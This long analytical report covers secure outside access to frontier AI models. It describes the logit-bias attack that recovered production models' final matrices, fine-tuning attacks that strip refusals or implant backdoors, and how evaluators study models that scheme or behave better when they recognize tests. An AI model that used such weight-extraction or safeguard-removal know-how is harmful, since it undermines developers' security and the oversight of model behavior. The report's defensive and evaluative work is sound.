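A simple model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two numbers, a and b, which its last matrix turns into the logits a, b and a + b. One prompt might produce 3, 1 and 4, and another 2, 5 and 7. After enough prompts, an outsider will notice that the third logit is always the sum of the other two. This reveals how the rows of the matrix relate to each other and that the model's vectors have only two numbers.

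Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities only for the most probable tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's logit. The researchers used the bias to move other tokens into the most probable group, then subtracted it from the results. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of coordinates. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's last matrix would cost less than $2,000.

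OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities that customers could see. This change also inconvenienced honest evaluators, who had used the same method to get the probability of an unlikely answer.

The last matrix alone is not enough to run a model. To recover GPT-3's last matrix, an attacker would need the full logits for at least 12,288 token positions. At 32 bits per logit, that is about 2.5 GB, which would take more than eight months to extract under RAND's hourly cap. An internal endpoint can reduce the risk further by returning scores only for the answers in approved tests.

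### Two scales of access

The same question is harder for evaluators outside the company, because the company has less control over them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides access into five categories. Category A is sampling, in which researchers send prompts and get outputs. B is fine-tuning, C is inspecting a model's internals, and D is modifying them. E covers related materials and information, such as training data, earlier checkpoints and details of the architecture.

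The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, uses a simpler scale in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the work.

| RUSI's level | What evaluators can see | Closest GovAI categories |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Basic sampling (A.1) |
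| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as logits or activations | Logits and probabilities (A.2), activations (C.2) |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and development documents | Parameters (C.1), training data (E.1), model information (E.4) |

The two scales classify logits differently. Bucknall and Trager counted them as a form of sampling and recommended that companies show them to trusted researchers through a research interface. Hurel and colleagues place them one level above ordinary outputs. This more cautious classification seems right given the 2024 attack, which Bucknall and Trager could not have known about.

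The GovAI categories, however, are more useful for protecting weights. RUSI's white-box level combines the weights with training data and documents, so a company that refuses "white-box access" may withhold records it could have shown without risk to the weights. Hurel and colleagues do separate these in a more detailed matrix, which rates the security risks of six types of access.

Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, because most tested behavior. The researchers they interviewed wanted to go beyond such tests. Interpretability research already required much more access, often including the ability to change a model's internals.

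### Assessors inside Anthropic

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm while the company uses it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can measure. Apollo therefore called for giving evaluators the same access as employees.

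In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six team members can use company hardware to access internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This access doesn't necessarily include the weights, since even Anthropic's employees need a second person's approval to access them. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. It gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

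METR has already published one assessment done inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and the work didn't require reading model weights. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

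The main obstacle was confidentiality. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning.

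In one respect, this was a step back from earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. However, the two assessments addressed different questions, and the speed of a company's research is an obvious trade secret.

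### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access as well. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

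| Assessor | What it studies | What it may see or run |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems; its own tests |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents; some of its own tests |
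| Goodfire | Training runs, through interpretability | Model internals |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assignment centers on model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The other three can do most of their work with outputs and records.

Publication has tighter limits. OpenAI can ask all three assessors to remove confidential information. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full findings. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce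 will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman's promise. These complaints are justified, but giving assessors the weights would resolve hardly any of them. Even with a full copy of the model, an assessor would not know what happened during training or how OpenAI's monitors responded, and could not publish results on internal models.

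### What a mediated tool can cover

A mediated tool fully covers tests that depend on written answers, including agent tasks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, provided that it offers the right checkpoint, with or without safeguards, and returns raw chains of thought to assessors who look for deception. If it also returns log-probabilities for supplied text, it covers multiple-choice and perplexity tests.

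Giving assessors an access key instead of the weights is also safer if an assessor's own security fails. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credits. The key only allowed them to run public models, and METR believes they got no sensitive information. A stolen key to a private model would be worse, but the model's developer could cancel the key, while it couldn't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

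Assessors need more than an endpoint to study a whole training run. If a run produced a million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, the text would come to about 40 GB, which would take over 11 years to export at 400 KB an hour. Assessors therefore have to search the transcripts where they are stored. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, which lets assessors do this without exposing any weights.

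Activations are harder to classify. A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, and its text may not reveal this. Assessors can look for signs of this recognition with a probe, a small formula that turns a layer's activations into a score. In a model as wide as Kimi K2, a tool that runs the probe internally returns 4 bytes per token instead of about 14 KB. That works well for a finished probe, but to develop a new one, assessors have to try many layers and formulas. They therefore need something closer to RAND's interface B, with any code allowed and only the output capped. Fine-tuning as a test requires a service that can also train the model, and studies of the parameters require a program that reads the weights.

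## Interpretability research that works on the parameters themselves

Interpretability researchers who study the weights themselves seem to have a stronger case for raw access than almost anyone else. By contrast, a trained probe needs only a model's activations.

### Reading activations and reading weights

Anthropic (2025) described its approach to interpretability, in which researchers first look for features, the building blocks that a model uses in its computations, and then trace the circuits through which these features interact to produce an answer. A common way to find features is to train a second network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features. This requires only recorded activations, so a service that returns them is enough. Tracing circuits often also requires changing a feature while the model runs, which the service would have to allow.

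Activations show what information is present at a layer, but not which weights put it there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that the second network has a different structure from the original. Researchers therefore can't easily relate its parts to the model's parameters or predict what an edit to the weights would do.

An activation service would leak the model's weights if it returned the activations on both sides of every weight matrix. A weight matrix turns each input vector into an output vector, so for a matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 weights, 7,168 independent pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to calculate every weight, apart from rounding errors. At 16 bits per number, these pairs take up 206 MB, twice as much as the matrix.

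### Splitting a matrix into components

Parameter decomposition is the most ambitious weight-based method. The goal is to write a model's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any one input. Each component should then perform a small, understandable part of the model's computation.

Suppose a tiny layer receives the input (1, 0) when the text is about dogs and (0, 1) when it is about cats, and doubles either one. The rows of its weight matrix are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Here are two ways to split the matrix:

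| | First component | Second component | Components needed for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | The first |
| Split B | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | Both |

Both splits add up to the original matrix. But in split B, the input (1, 0) produces (1, 1) from one component and (1, −1) from the other, and only their sum is the correct output, (2, 0). Split A is better because each input needs just one component.

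The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, came out in early 2025. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), this version adds up the components that matter most for an input and runs the model again with only those. Training adjusts the components to make the second run match the original model's output. The components must also add up to the original weights, and a penalty keeps them simple. Each component is as large as the full set of weights, so 100 components of a trillion-parameter model would take up 200 TB at 16 bits.

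The stochastic version, published in June 2025, uses much smaller components. Each belongs to a single matrix and consists of two vectors, one for the direction it reads from the input and one for the direction it writes to the output. A helper network estimates each component's causal importance for each token as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes changes in the model's output. A component with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 can be reduced by any amount.

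Removing components at random can miss serious flaws in a decomposition. Suppose a bad decomposition contains 100 useless pairs of components that add 0.05 and −0.05 to the same output. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing a random subset typically shifts the output by about 0.2. But removing only the negative components shifts it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), minimizes a sum of five terms:

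| Term | What it penalizes | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output after the adversary's removals | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output after random removals | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all components and tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Components that matter for many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Difference | The squared gap between the original weights and the sum of the components | 10,000,000 |

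The first two terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as distillation does. In the importance term, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty on an importance of 0.01 therefore rises from 0.0001 to 0.16, so training pushes small values to zero.

The frequency term discourages components that do two unrelated jobs. A component with a total importance of s incurs a penalty of s · log₂(1 + s). The penalty is 9.3 for one component that matters for four tokens, but 6.3 in total for two components that matter for two tokens each, so splitting the component lowers the penalty.

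### What the decompositions found

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained. They split 24 matrices, containing about 28 million weights in total, into 38,912 components. Only about 10,000 components were still in use at the end, and an average token needed 205 of them.

All the components together predicted text almost as well as the original model, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. With only the important components for each token, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the decomposition misses much of what the model learned. It also withstood only weak adversaries. The divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 to 40 when the adversary had 320 steps to search for damaging removals instead of 20. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think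 a decomposition should withstand every adversary, because a strong one can exploit random noise from components the model isn't really using. But they expect that a decomposition could withstand much stronger adversaries than this one did.

Many components had a recognizable function. After the text "<u, v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7 percent. Removing two components reduced this to 4.6 percent. The researchers also edited by hand a component that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", so that the model predicted the surprised face ":o" instead. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledged that they had picked an easy case.

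In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) questioned whether VPD works on larger models. Their method links each component to a feature in the activations. It trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD relies on the model's final output. They compared the two methods on one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen3-8B. An AI judge had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one component and one from another component. For Qwen3-8B, the judge was right 57 percent of the time with their components and 22 percent with VPD's, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

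This may be partly a matter of tuning, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several of VPD's settings usually need extensive adjustment for each new model. But it is still a reason not to assume that a method will transfer from a small model to a large one. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of the smallest GPT-2 model and found components for a known mechanism that picks the right name in sentences that mention two people. Nobody has yet published a full decomposition of a model close in size to the ones companies protect.

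### Neurons as ready-made parts

Other researchers argued in late 2026 that a model already has understandable parts. The second block in each layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the block's output. The vector is a column of the block's last weight matrix, so a program can read it directly from the weights.

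*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) interprets neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about the Gospel writer John. These subjects seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

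In October, Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, published a broader argument, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which examines what activates neurons and how they connect in circuits. The connections depend on the weights, although much of the evidence comes from activations. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The new estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one function, but Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

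Even if most neurons are understandable, there may be too many of them to follow. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that keeping only the strongest 7.8 percent of neurons in a model's chosen experts raised the loss by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that this result comes from a single model and extends the test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same loss limit fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

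*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Researchers therefore need to check a finding about a trained model by running the same method on a random one. This adds work but no security risk, because nobody needs to protect random weights.

### What has to leave the enclave

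The results of a decomposition range from a few kilobytes to many times the size of the model. The table shows sizes for the 67-million-parameter model, whose decomposed matrices take up 57 MB at 16 bits per weight.

| Result | Size | Compared with the decomposed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Helper network | 1,080 MB | 19 times |
| All 38,912 components | 242 MB | 4.3 times |
| The 10,000 components in use | 31 to 77 MB | 0.5 to 1.4 times |
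| A label of 50 bytes for each component in use | 0.5 MB | 1 percent |
| A graph of how 162 components influence each other | At most 0.1 MB | 0.2 percent |

Anyone who has the components can add them up to rebuild the model, except for the matrices for the token vectors, which Bushnaq and colleagues left out. The rebuilt model predicts text almost as well as the original, so a company has to guard the components as strictly as the weights. The same is true of the neurons' output vectors, which together make up a whole weight matrix in every layer.

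Graphs and labels are much safer. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their graphs show how strongly components influence each other but can't reproduce the model's output without the model. RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour would allow about four graphs of 162 components every hour.

A complete set of labels for a large model, however, would be too big to take out of the enclave. If the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-parameter model would have about 350 million components in use. Their labels would total 18 GB, which would take about five years to export under the same cap. Researchers would have to search the labels inside the enclave and take out only the ones they need.

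Labeling the components could also send a lot of data out of an enclave. Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write the labels through an outside service, sending it up to 30 passages of 41 tokens for each component. For 10,000 components, that is up to about 49 MB of text, which would take five days to leave an enclave under RAND's cap. If the model being studied is protected, the labeling model should run inside the enclave too.

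Even methods that learn from activations are best run next to the weights. Cao and colleagues' training procedure mainly needs the vectors that enter and leave a matrix, which an activation service could provide. But they trained on two billion tokens, and for the Qwen3-8B matrix, those vectors would take up about 33 TB, a million times as much as the matrix itself.

### Audited jobs and changing questions

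Training a decomposition suits an audited job because the program runs unattended for a long time and most of the tuning involves changing a few settings, which reviewers can leave adjustable. The amount of computation is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the review. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the helper network alone took about twice as much computation as training the 67-million-parameter model.

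Once the components exist, researchers repeatedly look up the texts that activate a component, remove some components and measure the new probability of a token, or draw a graph for a prompt. A few signed tools could do all of this. The bracket experiment, for example, needs only the prompt and the names of two components, and returns one probability.

Such tools must limit how many exact internal values they return, because a user could rebuild the weights from enough of them, as in a composition attack. A tool that returns only rounded probabilities reveals much less, but its output should still count toward the cap.

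Inventing a method is much harder through audited jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method changed "many times in response to experimental results". To study attention, they also had to devise new measures of how strongly two components interact, including a correction for the distance between tokens. Reviewing every version would have slowed this work down badly.

Review would hinder Cammarata's approach even more, because it calls for "rapid normal science" on the network itself, with AI agents running many experiments. If agents wrote 100 new scripts a day and each review took four hours, a company would need 50 full-time reviewers. Thiergart and colleagues would not allow such experiments on the protected weights. RAND's interface B, which needs no review, would allow them.

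Researchers could also do this work in an isolated room, where they could change their scripts as often as they liked. AI agents could help if the models behind them ran in the room too. Findings such as which neuron adds "John" are often short enough to write on paper. A trillion-parameter model in MXFP4 fits on a single machine with eight 80 GB chips, which is enough for reading neurons. Researchers would have to check that the rounding hasn't affected their findings.

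A full decomposition would be far too big for such a room. At the proportions of the 67-million-parameter model, the components and helper network for a trillion-parameter model would take up about 47 TB, and just holding them would require almost 600 chips. The room also makes collaboration harder. The eight people who developed VPD came from a company, a research program and independent work, and all would have needed clearance and would have had to travel regularly to the same place.

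### Developing methods on open models

Most of this research did not need a protected model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own small model, and Cao and colleagues used public models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Cammarata was able to use models as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even Shone and Dunlap, who worked with a company that has some of the most capable private models, used open ones. Researchers can therefore do the exploratory work on open models, with any software and as many agents as they like, and submit only the finished program for review. The raw access that popular interpretability software gives its users, which RAND warns about, is not a concern when the weights are already public.

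*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a good candidate for such a program. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find behavior that the fine-tuning added, such as a hidden backdoor. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. On a protected model, the program would have to read both full sets of weights, but it could return just a short list of suspicious neurons and the tokens they promote.

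A method may still fail when it moves to a private model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the neuron findings apply to their unpublished architectures, though it says at least some probably do. VPD's poor results on larger models show that size alone can make a method work less well. A company could reduce the risk of failure by training a small model with its private architecture and letting its researchers adapt the method there. The researchers would have raw access to that model, but its weights would be worth little to a thief.

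This leaves findings that appear only in the protected model and that no approved tool can explain. If the comparison of neurons turned up a possible backdoor, for instance, researchers would want to pursue every lead, and waiting for a review after each step could be dangerous if the model were already in use. A company should prepare an isolated room or a capped server for unreviewed code before that happens, because otherwise the quickest solution will be to give someone a copy of the weights.

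## Attacking one's own model by fine-tuning

To decide how well to guard a model, a company needs to know what a thief could do with it. Testing the finished model isn't enough, because it refuses many dangerous requests and a thief who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Safety teams therefore train their own model to stop refusing and then measure its abilities. They also use this method, called adversarial fine-tuning, to test whether a safeguard survives further training. Because the team is imitating someone with raw access to the weights, it may seem to need that access too.

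### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss, because anyone could then modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and ran it on the same software it uses to train its own reasoning models.

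One biology test shows why the extra training was necessary. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the human experts.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Models for comparison | OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
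| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with the open models | Slightly better overall | Not tested |

The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more biology tests. The tuned model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Much of the gain in biology came from the tuned model no longer refusing and making better use of web searches. Neither change helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused and seldom found anything useful online. It failed for more general reasons, such as giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them.

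OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned versions did not reach "High" capability, the company's term for a model that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The company did not release the tuned versions.

The comparison with other open models was cautious in that OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, so the others could probably do more than their scores suggest. But the attack may have been too weak, since the training sets were small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually lead to a dangerous model.

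### Models that never learned the dangerous material

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. This seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same cuts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more strictly. They reasoned that fine-tuning can easily restore knowledge a model has learned to withhold, but not knowledge it never learned. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. Even their more elaborate filter, which had a small language model check the flagged documents, added less than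 1 percent to the computation.

They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not weaken the protection either, though it quickly undid a competing safeguard. The filter did not affect the models' unrelated abilities.

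A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. None of the defenses in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. The study's questions tested knowledge of facts, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

The attack was also small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 an hour per chip, and used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the amount in the original training. The result is good evidence of how a casual attacker would fare, but weaker evidence for an attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed.

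### A benchmark for tamper resistance

Studies of safeguards have used different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had extra defenses. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied.

For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this limit, a broken model can be misclassified as dangerous. When they ignored the limit and trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B for maximum harm, its knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 percent, so it was more likely to comply with an attacker's requests but much less able to carry them out.

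All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. One defense lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18 percent on knowledge before the attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone offered no protection.

A weak attack can make a poor defense look good. When the attack was limited to 64 training steps and little harmful data, a defense called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same attack brought every defended model in that comparison to at least 0.82. A tool that mediates access to protect the weights also limits what the attacker can do, so its results may be just as misleading.

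### Fine-tuning through a service

Thinking Machines offers a service, Tinker, that shows how much fine-tuning people can do without handling the weights. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, users write a training program that runs on an ordinary computer, and the service does the heavy computation on its own chips. It offers models with between 1 billion and over 1 trillion parameters. The main operations, most of them from Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, are:

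| Operation | What the service does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| forward | Runs the model on the user's data | The loss and other outputs |
| forward_backward | Also computes gradients | The loss, outputs and gradients |
| forward_backward_custom | Does the same for a loss function the user has written | The same, plus the user's own measurements |
| optim_step | Updates the trainable weights | A response when the step is done |
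| sample | Generates text with the tuned model | The text |
| save_state | Stores the trained weights and optimizer state | The checkpoint's address |
| save_weights_for_sampler | Stores only the trained weights, for generating text | The checkpoint's address |
| save_weights_external | Stores the trained weights for use in other software | An address for downloading them |

The two functions that RAND proposed for fine-tuning can improve only a model's inputs, while Tinker also updates trainable weights and stores the result. Tinker can reveal less about the model, because a custom loss function needs only the log-probabilities of chosen tokens, while RAND's forward-pass function returns the whole output of the final layer.

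A company with a private model would still have to change a few things. It should keep the gradients inside the service, since they depend on the model's internal values. Thinking Machines also allows two kinds of custom loss function. One runs on the user's computer and receives log-probabilities but has no access to the weights. The other runs on the server, so the company would have to prevent it from reading the weights from memory.

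Thinking Machines has little reason to worry about such leaks, because Tinker is for models with public weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that even the company's own model, Inkling, is available on both Tinker and Hugging Face. Tinker is good evidence that researchers can work through such a service, but not that the service would prevent theft.

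### Low-rank adapters

Tinker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives the formula

W′ = W + BA,

where W is an original weight matrix and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The second row is twice the first, so the adapter can't change the two rows independently. A higher rank allows more varied changes.

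Tinker's default rank is 32. A matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 has about 51.4 million weights. At that rank, its adapter has 2 × 7,168 × 32 = 458,752 weights, or 0.9 percent as many. At 16 bits per weight, the matrix takes up 103 MB and the adapter 0.9 MB.

According to Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights*, the user can download the adapter and its settings but not the original weights. The examples in Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint* include a 102 MB file for generating text and a 306 MB file for continuing training. The second is three times as large, presumably because it also contains Adam's two averages for each weight. Other software can combine an adapter with the original model, but this requires a copy of the original, so someone who took only the adapter of a private model could not run the model.

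A safety team can query the tuned model through the service and export only the scores, so it doesn't need to download the adapter.

### What the service leaves out

A thief can change a stolen model in ways that Tinker doesn't offer:

| Change | What Tinker offers | How a company could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | Adapters only | A service or audited job that supports full training |
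| Pruning (removing weights) | Nothing | A signed program that removes a chosen share of the weights |
| Editing particular weights directly | Nothing | A signed program that applies a list of edits |
| Using a new optimizer | Adam and one alternative | An audited job for each new optimizer |

A service can also train all of a model's weights. Together AI's *API Reference* lists operations much like Tinker's, with the option to train either an adapter or all the weights. Full training is difficult because it needs so much hardware. Training a trillion-parameter model at 32 bits takes 16 TB of memory, which would fill 200 chips with 80 GB each, before counting activations. Training an adapter needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, which takes 25 such chips at 16 bits per weight.

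The other changes suit audited jobs because their results are test scores. Reviewing these jobs need not slow the development of new attacks, since researchers can invent them on open models, as Hossain's and O'Brien's teams did.

### Whether adapters underestimate a thief

Adapters seem to remove refusals almost as effectively as full training. Hossain and colleagues measured an average harmfulness score across the 21 models of 0.82 after training all the weights on harmful data and 0.81 after training adapters.

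Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters also matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at a rank of 1. This is probably because a right-or-wrong reward carries very little information. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model answered about 10,000 problems 32 times each. At one bit per answer, the rewards carried about 320,000 bits, and the smallest possible adapter for this model has about 3 million weights. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so a team could probably have obtained similar results with adapters.

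Adapters are less reliable for teaching a model many new facts. Thinking Machines found that they learn less efficiently than full training once the dataset exceeds their capacity. Its very rough rule is to use at least as many adapter weights as there are tokens to learn from. By this rule, an 8-billion-parameter model would need a rank of about 110, well above Tinker's default, for the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's attack. O'Brien and colleagues used full training in two runs and adapters in two others, but reported the average of all four, so their results don't show which worked better.

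Training more weights doesn't always make an attack stronger. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) used fine-tuning to recover private data that models had memorized. Training all the weights recovered more data than training adapters did from the two smallest models, but much less from the two larger ones.

Testing with adapters may also overestimate how well an implanted behavior survives fine-tuning. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors better than adapters do, because it overwrites the weights that contain them. The same may be true of some safeguards. For example, if a company trained a model to show a dangerous ability only when given a password, that lock might survive an adapter but fail under full fine-tuning.

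Poor settings can make adapters look weaker than they are. Adapters need a much higher learning rate than full training, and Thinking Machines notes that people who forget this often conclude that adapters don't work. *Structure Over Scale* reports that raising the rank too far can make reinforcement learning collapse. A failed attack is therefore convincing only if the team has tried many settings, as Hossain's did.

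A company can reasonably use adapters for most of its tests, then repeat the most important ones with full fine-tuning, especially when a safeguard appears to hold. Both methods can run inside a weight enclave without giving anyone raw access.

### Keeping and deleting the weakened models

Every successful attack creates a model that is more dangerous than the original. Anyone who steals it does not have to collect data, choose settings or pay for training. The company should therefore protect it at least as strictly as the original.

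Eight of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* change the weights, so trying 40 settings for each would create 320 modified versions of a single model. Saving them all as full 16-bit copies would take 640 TB if the model had a trillion parameters.

Adapters are small, which saves space but makes them easier to steal. A 102 MB adapter is about 0.1 percent of the 100 GB a year that RAND's fourth level would allow to leave for a 2 TB model. Anyone who had already stolen the original model could add the adapter and have the weakened version immediately. With an open model such as gpt-oss, anyone can download the original, so a thief would need only the adapter. A company that based its precautions on file size would protect adapters far too loosely.

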